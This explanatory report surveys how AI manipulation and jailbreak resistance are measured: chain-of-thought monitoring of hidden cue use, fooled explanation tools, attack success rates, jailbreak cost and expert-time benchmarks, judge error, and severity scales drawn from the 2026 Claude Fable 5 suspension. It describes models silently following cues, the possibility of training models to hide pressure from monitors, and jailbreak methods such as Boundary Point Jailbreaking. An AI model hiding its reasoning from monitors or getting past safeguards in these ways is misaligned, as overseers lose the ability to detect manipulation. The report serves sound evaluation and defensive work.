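The evaluation group METR replied to Anthropic's results in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It argued that a model can easily leave a cue out of its written reasoning if it can use the cue immediately, but has to write something down if using the cue takes several steps. METR therefore gave models math problems too hard for them, with clues that were themselves puzzles. For example, an email might give the answer as four more than the solution to a riddle.

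METR examined 21,272 runs in which the clues were too complex for the models to use without written reasoning. It found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed how it had worked out the clue nor mentioned using one. This is a looser standard than Anthropic's, because a model could pass by showing the calculation without saying where it came from. METR also built a detector that was given the reasoning but not the clue. It caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged about 4% of the others.

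*CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (Dhoot, 2026) found a similar pattern in 11 models answering science questions. With simple cues, GPT-5.5 silently chose the suggested wrong answer 38 percentage points more often than it chose that answer without a cue. With cues that required a calculation, the increase was at most 5 points for any model, and models that followed such a cue usually wrote out the calculation. But models differ in which tasks they need written reasoning for. Most of the models couldn't multiply large numbers without writing out the steps, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could.

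This is encouraging for detecting complicated plans, such as sabotage, but less so for measuring manipulation by users. A model doesn't need to calculate anything to agree with a user who says "I'm sure it's B", and METR counts the professor's opinion among the simplest clues. METR's detector also caught nearly all uses of simple clues, but the problems were so hard that a correct answer without a proper derivation would look suspicious. A loan decision has no such derivation, and the same debts can support approval or refusal.

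Zaman and Srivastava (2025) raise a different objection in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* They argue that an explanation can be incomplete without being false, because no short text can include everything that affected an answer. In their tests of three small models, at least 80% of the explanations for changed answers left out the cue. When they replaced such explanations with three dots, the answer often changed, in up to 60% of cases in one setting. The text had therefore helped produce the answer without mentioning the cue.

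Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many explanations for each question. For one model, the chance that at least one of 16 mentioned the professor was close to 90%. But a model that mentioned the professor only 13% of the time would reach 89% in 16 independent attempts, and a lender normally keeps only one explanation per decision, so the high figure is not very reassuring. They are right that an omission doesn't make the rest of an explanation false, but a tester looking for manipulation needs the part that was omitted.

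### Explanation tools for scoring rules

Scoring rules don't output reasons for their scores, so lenders use separate tools to explain complicated rules. Two popular tools are LIME and SHAP. LIME makes many small changes to an applicant's data, records how the score changes and fits a simple formula to the results. SHAP takes the difference between the applicant's score and the average score and divides it among the fields in the data. If the average is 60 and an applicant scores 48, SHAP might attribute 9 of the 12 missing points to debts and 3 to a short work history.

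LIME and SHAP both produce explanations after the fact, so Rudin's objection applies to them: an explanation can differ from the model it describes. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) found that someone can deliberately exploit this difference. They built classifiers that discriminated by race, yet both tools gave harmless-looking explanations for them. Their tests included data from COMPAS, the risk-assessment tool that American courts use. *SHLIME* (2025), a later attempt to foil such attacks, reprints the COMPAS results.

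The manipulator here is the lender, not the applicant, and it wants to mislead an auditor. But the result matters for any test that relies on explanations, because a dishonest lender could pass it. An auditor also needs the lender's record of real decisions to check whether similar applicants got similar results.

Even a perfectly accurate explanation won't reveal most gaming of a scoring rule. If an applicant borrows $1,800 from a relative for a day, the tool may correctly report that high savings raised the score. It can't report that the money was borrowed, because that information was not an input to the rule. Similarly, a language model misled by a false claim about the branch manager can cite that claim openly. The lender can learn from the explanation which statement to check, but not whether it is true.

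### What stated reasons add to a measure

A model's stated reasons are most useful when the outcome alone reveals little. A lender that has run each file through the model only once can't tell whether a decision changed, but it can see that the reasoning relied on the manager's supposed agreement. The reasoning may also treat giving in as a serious option even when the model keeps its answer. Like a small probability margin, this suggests that stronger pressure might succeed.

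Silence is much weaker evidence. Suppose users' pressure changes 20 decisions out of 100, and the model discloses it in 12 of them. Of the 88 decisions with no disclosure, 8 result from pressure, or about 9%, which is roughly half the original 20% risk for any one file. If the disclosure rate were 25%, as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 15 of the 95 silent decisions would result from pressure, or about 16%, so the lender would learn very little from silence.

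Gema and colleagues tested how much a model's reasoning helps a monitor detect answers tailored to the user. GPT-5.6 Luna rated answers for signs of tailoring, first from the conversation and final answer alone, then with the reasoning as well. With the reasoning, it rated the tailored answer higher than the untailored one in about 71% to 73% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Adding the reasoning raised this by only 1 to 2 percentage points when the cue to tailor the answer was in the user's message, and by no detectable amount when the cue came through a tool. A weaker monitor, GPT-4o mini, gained 2 to 3 points in both cases.

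Training could make the reasons even less informative. Dhoot found that models often wrote out how they had used a cue even when they could have used it without saying so, but warned that they could stop doing this if developers trained them against monitors. A developer that penalized every mention of a user's pressure might get a model that gives in just as often but no longer mentions the pressure. Only a matched comparison would then show that the model was as easy to manipulate as before.

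## How is resistance to safeguard bypassing measured, and when can results be compared?

Some users manipulate a model to get help that its developer has forbidden, such as instructions for making a weapon, rather than to change its opinion. They have to get past the model's safeguards, which include training to refuse harmful requests and separate filters that check what users type and what the model answers. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets it to do what its safeguards should prevent, and a universal jailbreak works on many different forbidden requests.

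Jailbreak testers don't have to separate good arguments from bad ones, as persuasion testers do, because a model should refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent however good the user's argument is. The hard part is deciding how much effort to allow the attacker. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, has found weaknesses in every system it has tested (*Frontier AI Trends Report*, 2025). A yes-or-no test therefore does little to distinguish between systems, just as it does little to distinguish between voting rules. Testers instead measure how often attacks succeed, how far a safety score falls under attack, or how much money or expert time it takes to find a universal jailbreak.

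### How often attacks succeed

The attack success rate is the most common measure. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, publishes current estimates in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* of the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical or biological weapons. The tracker covers 54 models and includes both single messages and longer conversations. In November 2026, the rate for chemical weapons was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. Gemini 4 Neon's rate for biological weapons was 6.2%.

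A model that refused every request would score a perfect zero, just as a model that never changed its answers would have a perfect flip rate. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index designed to prevent this by also giving models credit for answering harmless requests. It combines four public tests with a new one that checks whether models still refuse when common jailbreak techniques are used. But anyone designing such an index has to decide how many needless refusals are as bad as one harmful answer, and a model that refuses too much can get the same score as one that refuses too little.

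The rate also counts every success equally, whether the model reveals a minor detail or a complete procedure. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed a separate scale for jailbreak severity, as Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

### How far safety falls under attack

The industry consortium MLCommons compares each system with itself. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, define

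resilience gap = share of safe responses to plain requests − share of safe responses to the same requests under attack.

One test starts with 1,200 harmful requests in 12 categories, such as violent crime, privacy and self-harm. Software rewrites each request with every jailbreak technique in the test, and a language model judges whether each response is safe. This is a matched comparison because the versions of each request differ only in the technique used.

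Across 39 systems, the average share of safe responses fell 19.8 percentage points under jailbreak attack, from 79.9% to 60.1%. Every system's score fell. Goel and colleagues also convert each score into one of five grades. Four systems kept the same grade under attack, 29 dropped one grade and six dropped two. MLCommons's statement that no model "achieved a jailbreak score equal to their safety rating" is therefore true of the scores but not of the grades.

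Systems with the same grade can differ widely in how often they give unsafe responses. In MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, a system is graded "Good" if between 7.7% and 23.1% of its responses are unsafe. Its rate could rise from 8% to 23% without changing the grade, while a rise from 23% to 24% would lower it.

A small gap isn't necessarily a good result either. Sexual content had the smallest gap of the 12 categories, at 6.4 points, but also the lowest share of safe responses under attack, at 52.9%. The systems had answered so many of these requests without a jailbreak that the share of safe responses had less room to fall. A buyer therefore needs the score under attack as well as the gap.

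The gap also depends on which techniques are included, because the benchmark weights them equally. Suppose a test includes ten techniques, two of which lower the safe share by 50 points while the other eight have no effect. The average gap is 10 points, but an attacker who knows which techniques work can lower the safe share by 50. Similarly, Goel and colleagues found that two techniques had a large effect on the overall score and one had almost none. They note that including weak techniques makes the average effect look smaller.

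### How much a universal jailbreak costs

In July 2026 FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in California, published a leaderboard that ranks models by what an attacker would have to pay to bypass their safeguards. To arrive at the prices, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (*AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026) collected 67 known jailbreak techniques and had software combine them at random into 1,000 different attacks. An experienced tester put together another 500. They then tried these attacks on 72 requests about each of five kinds of threat: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber.

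Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so each attack was first tried on eight requests per subject. Attacks that succeeded on at least half of these were tried on 24 new requests, and those that again succeeded on at least half were tried on all 72. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests about one subject.

| | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
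|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

A price is easier to understand than a success rate, and it reflects how long an attacker has to search. But it depends heavily on how the tester defines it. The averages in the table are the total spent on random attacks divided by the number of jailbreaks found, which for Grok 4.5 was about $3,700 divided by 63. A real attacker needs only one jailbreak, and many of the 63 may be small variations on the same idea.

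Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate the cost to an attacker who tries the attacks one by one, checks each on eight requests, confirms the promising ones on about 100 and stops at the first that works. This estimate is higher when the successful attacks closely resemble one another. For cyber requests, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives Grok 4.5's average cost as $24, compared with $206 for the one-by-one attacker and $954 for one who skips the eight-request check, all for the same safeguards. Timm and colleagues found that changing the assumptions changed the costs but never the models' ranking.

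The price also depends on factors unrelated to safeguards. It is proportional to what the developer charges for each query, so doubling those charges would make a model twice as expensive to break without making it any safer. The price also excludes the time that an attacker without FAR.AI's software would have to spend building something similar.

The figures for the two strongest models are lower bounds because an exact estimate would require dividing by the number of jailbreaks found, which was zero. None of the 1,000 random attacks worked, but some of the hundreds of millions of other combinations might. If 3 in every 1,000 combinations worked, a random sample of 1,000 would miss all of them about 5% of the time (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The testers can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 work, and they convert this limit into dollars.

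This result depends more on the size of the test than on the model. Timm and colleagues report the same lower bound, $14,200, for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on every subject. They report it for Grok 4.5 on biological requests too, although Grok's price for chemical requests is only $102. These figures don't show which of the two strongest models is harder to break, or whether the real price is $15,000 or $15 million.

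### How long it takes an expert

The AI Security Institute measures how long its experts take to bypass safeguards. In its reported tests of two leading systems released six months apart, the experts looked for a universal jailbreak for biological misuse. They broke the earlier system in 10 minutes with a publicly known method. The later system took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and they had to develop a new jailbreak.

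This is good evidence that safeguards can improve quickly, but the factor of 40 comes from comparing two single results. It could be too high, because the 10 minutes exclude the work of discovering the public method. It could also be too low, because the experts were probably more skilled when they tested the later system. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Xander Davies calls attack time a "pretty rough metric" and says his team is looking for better ones.

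A single figure can't describe a model's resistance across all subjects. Davies gives an example of a model that took about five hours to break for biological requests but about 10 minutes for other harmful ones. Developers put the most effort into a few subjects, so a model can do very well in official tests of those subjects while people online easily get it to produce harmful content on others. Recent models from different companies took between about 30 minutes and five hours to break.

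More capable models are not much more resistant to attacks. The institute compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, and capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. It attributes most of the difference between models to how much work companies put into their safeguards. A buyer therefore can't assume that a newer, more capable model is also safer.

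Measuring expert time has an important advantage over running a fixed list of attacks, because an expert can read the model's replies and try something else. But the result depends on the expert. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack, and someone who had just broken a closely related model might need much less.

Some developers report how many hours testers spent trying to bypass safeguards without success. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic reported that testers attacked an early version of its safeguards for an estimated 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. If testers find universal jailbreaks at a steady average rate *r* per hour, the chance of finding none in *T* hours is *e*^(−*rT*), which falls to 5% when *rT* is about 3. After 3,000 hours without finding one, we can therefore be 95% confident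 that *r* is below about one per 1,000 hours.

That limit is less reassuring for a model with millions of users. At a rate of one jailbreak per 1,000 hours, we would expect 10,000 equally skilled people, each trying for an hour, to find about ten. When Anthropic later invited the public to attack a newer version, one participant found a universal jailbreak.

### What a success rate has to specify

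Researchers often compare success rates to decide which system is safer or which attack is stronger. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many such comparisons are unsound. They treat the success rate as an estimate, like the survival rate in a medical trial. A trial is useful because doctors can learn from it about patients who weren't in it, and we should likewise be able to learn from a jailbreak test about attacks that the testers didn't run.

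A tester therefore has to specify which probability the rate is meant to estimate. Chouldechova and colleagues do this with a threat model in three parts:

- The success criterion defines which responses count as harmful.
- The distribution of goals describes what attackers ask for and how often they ask for each thing.
- The conditions cover what attackers know, what they are able to do and what resources they have.

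The tester also has to decide how to combine repeated attempts at the same goal. An attack success rate is usually the share of goals that attackers achieve rather than the share of attempts that succeed, and one goal may take hundreds of attempts.

Chouldechova and colleagues set two requirements for a comparison. Conceptual coherence means that the two probabilities are worth comparing. A doctor wouldn't judge a new drug by comparing its two-year survival rate with an old drug's three-year rate. Measurement validity means that each number measures the probability it is said to measure. A comparison can meet either requirement without the other, and a larger sample doesn't help with either.

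### One attempt or a hundred

Repeated attempts are the simplest way to break conceptual coherence. If an attack succeeds with probability *p* each time, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

If an attack has a 1% chance of succeeding on each attempt, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Two testers could therefore correctly report attack success rates of 1% and 63% for the same model and attack.

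The formula does not reliably convert one figure into the other, because an average rate of 1% can arise in different ways, as these invented models show.

| | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 392 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every request has a 1% chance | 1% | 10% | 63% | 98% |
| Half of requests have a 2% chance, the rest none | 1% | 9% | 43% | 50% |
| One request in 100 always succeeds, the rest never | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

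The three models look identical after one attempt per request. After 100 attempts, an attacker with a particular goal is very likely to achieve it against the first model and very unlikely to against the third. GPT-6.2 Astra's 1.4% could likewise mean anything from 1.4% to 76% over 100 independent attempts, depending on how the chance of success varies between requests.

Chouldechova and colleagues found that a published comparison of two jailbreak methods on the model Llama 2 gave one method far more tries than the other. The reported success rates were 89% for the new method and 31% for the established one. But the new method's rate was based on the most promising of 392 responses to each request, while the established method's was based on one final response. With 392 tries, even a method that works 1% of the time on every request would succeed at least once on 98% of them. The new method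 may still be better, but we can't tell from these figures.

Attackers may not need a special method. On a small version of Llama 2, Chouldechova and colleagues repeated 160 undisguised requests 50 times each and obtained at least one "harmful" response to 83% of them. An earlier study used the same requests to test 17 jailbreak methods. The best succeeded 88% of the time, and most of the others less than 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that some sophisticated methods achieve little more than repeating the request does. A fair test of a new method has to compare it with repeating the undisguised request the same number of times.

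Testers could remove this problem by publishing success rates after 1, 10 and 100 attempts, or the results for each request, so that others can work out the figure they need. They have to record this detail during the experiment, because they usually can't recover it afterwards.

### Requests that aren't harmful

Another fault was that some of the 160 requests didn't clearly break the rules of major AI companies, though all were supposed to. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and another asked how adult content creators manage their online presence. A model that answers these hasn't done anything unsafe. Chouldechova and colleagues also found that answering only one of the ten requests about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's rules. Seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable.

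This test lacks measurement validity. The earlier study reported that 31% to 52% of the requests succeeded without any jailbreak, depending on the model. Such high rates could mean that the models were very unsafe or that many of the requests were harmless. A company could improve its score by making its model refuse ordinary questions about dating.

Timm and colleagues took more care with their requests, and had outside experts rate half of them for whether they made technical sense and whether they had a legitimate use. The experts mostly agreed about biology, nuclear and cyber requests but agreed less about chemistry and explosives, where the same information often has industrial or educational uses. Even carefully chosen requests will cause some disagreement, because people have different views about what a model should refuse.

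It is also hard to know what real attackers ask for. A test with equal numbers of requests about biology and explosives gives both topics equal weight, although attackers may ask about one much more often. Developers could estimate the proportions from their records of blocked requests, but those records leave out attackers nobody noticed.

### Errors by the automated judge

Testers can't read hundreds of thousands of responses, so a language model usually decides which attacks succeeded. If this judge recognizes a share *t* of the real successes and wrongly counts a share *f* of the failures as successes, then

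measured rate = *t* × true rate + *f* × (1 − true rate).

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that each have a true attack success rate of 50%. The judge correctly labels 80% of each system's responses, but its errors differ between the two. For the first system, it identifies 76% of the successful attacks and counts 16% of the failed ones as successes, so the measured rate is 46%. For the second, those figures are 90% and 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. The second system looks considerably less safe, although the two are equally easy to break.

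The judges in current benchmarks make enough errors to distort the results. When Goel and colleagues checked the MLCommons judge on responses to disguised requests, it missed 17.1% of the unsafe responses and flagged 29.7% of the safe ones as unsafe. The judge rated 39.9% of the 39 systems' responses under attack as unsafe, but if those error rates held, the true figure would be only about 19%.

The same correction can't work for the undisguised requests. A judge that wrongly flagged 29.7% of safe responses would report 29.7% as unsafe even if every response were safe, but it reported only 20.1%, so it must raise fewer false alarms on these requests. Part of the 19.8-point resilience gap may therefore come from the judge getting worse under attack rather than the systems getting less safe. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that the judge isn't accurate enough for a finished benchmark, though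 they consider its results stable enough for grading.

FAR.AI's judge makes the opposite error and undercounts successful attacks. It missed 23.6% of real successes but wrongly counted only 2.3% of failures as successes. For biological requests, it missed a third of the successes. At that rate, an attack that worked on every biological request would have a measured success rate of about 67%, below the 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak.

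This may be one reason random attacks produced no universal jailbreak for biology against any of the four models. However, the estimate is based on only 60 successful responses, and some expert attacks reached 75% on biology against the older Grok 4.3.

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that testers check the judge separately for each system and each attack method, and correct the results if the errors differ. Rearranging the formula gives

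true rate = (measured rate − *f*) ÷ (*t* − *f*).

For most models, estimating how often a judge misses successful attacks requires only money and people to label responses. For the strongest models it may be impossible, because there are too few successful attacks to check. Timm and colleagues had people label 200 responses from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. After a second review, none of the responses was a successful attack, so the researchers couldn't estimate the judge's miss rate for those models.

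Even if a judge made no scoring errors, its scores would not show whether a harmful answer was useful. FAR.AI's judge checks whether a response is specific and relevant, but not whether it is correct. The AI Security Institute warns that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, because the information could be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use.

### Long conversations and unnamed systems

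Tests also differ in conversation length. The MLCommons benchmark covers only English requests in a single exchange. FAR.AI sends one message, sometimes followed by a prepared second one, while Gray Swan's figures also cover longer conversations. In tests by Tang and colleagues, five turns of pressure from a simulated user were too few to show how often models give in. A single-exchange test of safeguards may overstate resistance for the same reason. Testers could fix most of this problem by agreeing on a few conversation lengths and reporting results for each separately.

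A buyer also needs to know which systems the results describe. MLCommons doesn't name the 39 systems, because its policy is to keep results anonymous while a benchmark is in development. The AI Security Institute doesn't name the systems whose safeguards took 10 minutes and seven hours to bypass. Both sets of results show how much safeguards vary, but without names they don't help anyone choose a model, and outside researchers can't repeat the tests.

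Researchers don't have to keep the names of the models they test secret. Those who find a flaw in ordinary software often tell the company first and publish 30 to 90 days later, to give it time to fix the flaw. Similarly, FAR.AI sent the developers an unredacted report before it published the results with the models' names.

Secrecy about the attacks is hard to avoid, because criminals can use published attacks and developers can block those exact prompts without fixing the underlying weakness. The model's score would then improve more than its safeguards. If testers keep the attacks secret, however, outsiders have to trust that they were realistic and equally strong for every model. A trusted third party could check the attacks, but most buyers would still be unable to verify the result themselves.

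### Attackers who adapt

A fixed set of attacks makes models easy to compare because each faces the same test, but real attackers can change their approach after each refusal. Timm and colleagues left out methods that repeatedly adjust an attack to the target's responses because running them against every model would have been too expensive. They describe their test as a minimum standard, which a model can pass and still be insecure.

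Comparing the expert's attacks with random ones gives some idea of how much skill matters. Against Grok 4.5, 6% of the random attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert's. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 2% and 46%. The expert chose techniques from experience, without tailoring them to a particular model, so someone who studied one model's replies might do better still. Testers should assume that such a person also knows how the safeguards work, following Kerckhoffs's principle.

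Giving attackers more freedom makes results harder to compare. If one team breaks a model in five hours and another team breaks a different model in seven, the difference may come from the teams. The same team could attack both models with equal time and money, but what it learned from the first would help it attack the second. Using several teams and varying the order would reduce this effect, but it would cost much more and still measure only what those teams could do.

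Even with better testing, a failed search doesn't prove that no jailbreak exists. More attempts can give a tighter upper limit on how often a known kind of attack succeeds, but not on how often a method nobody has thought of would succeed. Davies says that whenever defenders have made progress, his team has developed more sophisticated attacks.

The systems change too. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, the US government restricted access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 because of a cybersecurity jailbreak that has since been addressed. Two weeks after the government lifted the restrictions, FAR.AI tested the model and found no universal jailbreak. Testers can keep results current by repeating the test whenever the safeguards or the known attacks change, but each result describes only the version tested and the attacks available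 at the time.

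## What do governments and developers rely on without an agreed measure?

When someone reports a jailbreak, the developer has to decide how urgently to fix it, and a government may have to decide whether people can keep using the model in the meantime. They have no agreed scale for either decision, so they rely on the developer's own tests, the account of whoever found the problem, and negotiation. In June 2026, the US government and Anthropic disagreed for more than two weeks about how serious one jailbreak was, while a widely used model stayed offline.

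### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share an underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organizations for defensive security work. Fable 5 was available to everyone, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes its safeguards as the strongest the company had ever applied to a model.

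Within days, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon had got past those safeguards. On June 12 the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, writes in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) that the government had never before used export controls in this way to restrict an AI model.

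On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a selected group, which Fortune (2026) puts at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Mythos 5 had weaker safeguards but returned first, presumably because the government could control who used it.

The administration said it acted on national security grounds. It feared that hostile actors could use a jailbreak to get around the safeguards, and it described the source of the report as a "highly credible trusted partner". According to CNAS, it issued the order after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model.

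Anthropic first said it had received only "verbal evidence" of a possible jailbreak, which it called narrow. After reviewing the report, it said Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to find several software flaws and to write exploit code for one of them. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had enabled only routine defensive work.

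Neither side has published Amazon's report, the prompts or the names of the flaws, so outsiders can't repeat Anthropic's tests. The administration also hasn't published its own assessment of the danger. Anthropic's results are good evidence that what the researchers obtained was not unique to Fable 5, but a flaw is easier to find when someone says where to look, and Anthropic doesn't explain how much guidance it gave the weaker models. The administration had a reason to act before it knew how much the technique could unlock. If it had unlocked more, anyone could have obtained abilities that Anthropic had reserved for a few trusted organizations.

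The suspension ended without a public agreement about how severe the jailbreak had been. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. That figure doesn't show how well the filter blocks variations on the technique. Anthropic also reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing body, considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If that is right, the safeguards were already strong on June 12, and the best-documented technical change since then is that they now block one particular technique.

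### A jailbreak that unlocks something harmless

The dispute was partly about what Fable 5's filters are for. In early July, Anthropic explained that it sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. It prohibits some, such as writing ransomware. It also tries to block high-risk requests that have legitimate uses, such as writing code to exploit a flaw. Low-risk requests include finding flaws that other models can already find, and benign ones include fixing known flaws.

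The filters also block many low-risk requests, because a filter that stops only clearly dangerous requests will miss some of the dangerous ones. Anthropic calls this a safety margin and made it wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A user who gets the model to answer one of these low-risk requests has jailbroken it, since its safeguards were set to block the request, but Anthropic would have allowed the request if its filters had been more precise. Anthropic says that Amazon's jailbreak was of this kind.

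A wider margin therefore protects against dangerous requests but creates more opportunities for harmless jailbreaks. Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar problem in tests that counted answers about dating apps as successful attacks. A report that someone has jailbroken a model is little evidence of danger without details of what the jailbreak unlocked.

### Anthropic's draft scale

Anthropic proposed to grade this on a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The published version is an early draft. Its levels run from 0 (informational) through low, medium and high to 4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one before. A grader scores the jailbreak on four axes:

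- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. The top score of 4 is for output that matches an expert's work or greatly speeds experts up, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. Output that is often wrong scores lower, because the attacker needs expertise to pick out what works.
- **Breadth** is the number of different targets or tasks on which the technique works. A technique that works on only one software flaw scores 0.
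- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort, and how little skill with language models, an attacker who knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public technique gets the full score. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, scores 0.

If the capability gain is 0, the grader assigns the jailbreak level 0 and stops there. Otherwise the grader adds the four scores and converts the sum into a level. Graders can raise this level, for example if no fix is likely soon or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous in combination with another, but they can't lower it.

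Because the scores are added, a high score on one axis can make up for a low score on another. A secret technique that gives attackers an expert's abilities could get the same total as a well-known one that gives them modest help. The two call for different responses, so anyone acting on the level also needs to see the four scores. The level can also change without any change to the model. If the researcher who found a jailbreak posts it online, its discoverability score rises from 0 to the maximum in a day.

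On this scale, the argument about Fable 5 would have depended on the first axis, capability gain. If Anthropic's tests were sound, the gain was probably 0, which makes the jailbreak level 0 whatever its other scores. If the technique could have unlocked what only Mythos 5 was supposed to do, the gain was high. Testers can investigate this narrower question without settling whether the jailbreak was dangerous, but they would still have needed the evidence that neither side published.

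Anthropic's scale would probably put the company's own case at the bottom, which is convenient for Anthropic. But four days before Anthropic's first outline, CNAS had proposed the same criterion, that officials should treat a jailbreak as less severe if it unlocks only what is already available.

### The same behavior at two levels

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw that let attackers run almost any code on an affected machine. The flaw was in Log4j, a widely used program that records what other software does. IBM's *What is Log4Shell?* estimates that 10% of all digital assets were vulnerable, including websites, cloud services and servers.

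Suppose someone had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and gotten it to find the Log4Shell flaw just before it became known. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could have found the flaw then, so the jailbreak would have given an attacker something new and dangerous. If someone gets a model to find the same flaw today, the attacker gains nothing, because the flaw is public and every scanner detects it. The capability gain and the level both fall to 0, even though the model does the same thing in both cases.

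The example also shows why graders need to be able to raise a level. A technique that finds only Log4Shell scores 0 for breadth, which lowers its total even though the flaw is among the most dangerous ever found. The draft lists this situation, a hidden critical flaw in widely used software, as a reason to assign a level above the calculated one.

A moving baseline helps someone decide how urgently to respond, since an attacker who can get the same help elsewhere doesn't need the jailbreak. But it also means that a severity level can't measure how easily users manipulate a model. If one company releases a powerful model with poor safeguards, jailbreaks of every other company's model can become less severe, even though those models are no harder to manipulate.

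0DIN, which pays researchers for reporting jailbreaks, uses a scoring system that gives close to the opposite answer in such cases because it measures how widespread a weakness is. According to 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, a technique's score from 0 to 10 depends on how many companies' models it affects, how many subjects it works on and how dangerous the results are. The number of companies affected accounts for 40% of the score, so a technique that gets the same trivial exploit out of every major model would earn 4 points before the other criteria were counted. The same technique would be at level 0 on Anthropic's scale, which measures what one more instance of a weakness adds.

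### Universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion

Hayum's proposal has four axes as well, and they overlap with Anthropic's.

| What the grader asks | Anthropic's draft | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous is what the attacker gets? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many requests does it work on? | Breadth, within cybersecurity | Universality, from one prompt to several unrelated subjects |
| How much skill does it take to use? | Ease of weaponization | Diffusion, in part |
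| Who can get hold of it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| Does it work in long conversations, or when the model acts as an agent? | No separate axis | Depth |

The main addition is depth, or how far into a task a jailbreak keeps working. A jailbreak may get one forbidden answer and then fail at the next message, which is of limited use to someone who wants an agent to carry out a many-step cyberattack. CNAS reports that the British AI Security Institute, testing Fable 5, found a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours but needed days to extend it to longer agent tasks. Anthropic's draft could capture some of this difference under ease of weaponization, but a separate axis makes it visible.

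CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and then judge the risk, but it doesn't combine its axes into a single score. The response could range from patching the jailbreak to checking users' identities or cutting off access. Under this procedure, the government would have run its own comparison with weaker models in June before deciding what to do about Fable 5. Officials who fear an attack may not want to wait for these tests, so a workable version would also need a rule for the first few days.

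New attack methods can make any grade out of date. CNAS describes Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which the AI Security Institute developed in February 2026. An attacker who sees only refusals can't tell which changes to a prompt would help, so the method starts by adding random distortions to a set of harmful prompts until some get through. The attacker adjusts extra text placed in front of the prompts to raise the share that gets through, then removes the distortion little by little, improving the text at each stage, until it works on the undistorted prompts. A jailbreak that needed months of specialist work before such a method existed may need much less afterwards, so its discoverability grade would have to go up.

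### Grading a finding and grading a system

Both proposals grade one jailbreak at a time, while regulators and buyers usually want to know about the whole system. They can't judge this from a list of graded jailbreaks, because its length depends on how hard people have looked. A model with no reported jailbreaks may have excellent safeguards, or it may have so few users that nobody has tried to jailbreak it.

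Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that in June 2026 Apostol Vassilev of the US standards agency NIST published a proof that no finite set of safeguards can resist every possible prompt. The proof doesn't establish how hard the remaining jailbreaks are to find or how much harm they would do. Measuring either for a whole system would require searching for jailbreaks, and the costs, hours and success rates that testers now report for such searches are hard to compare.

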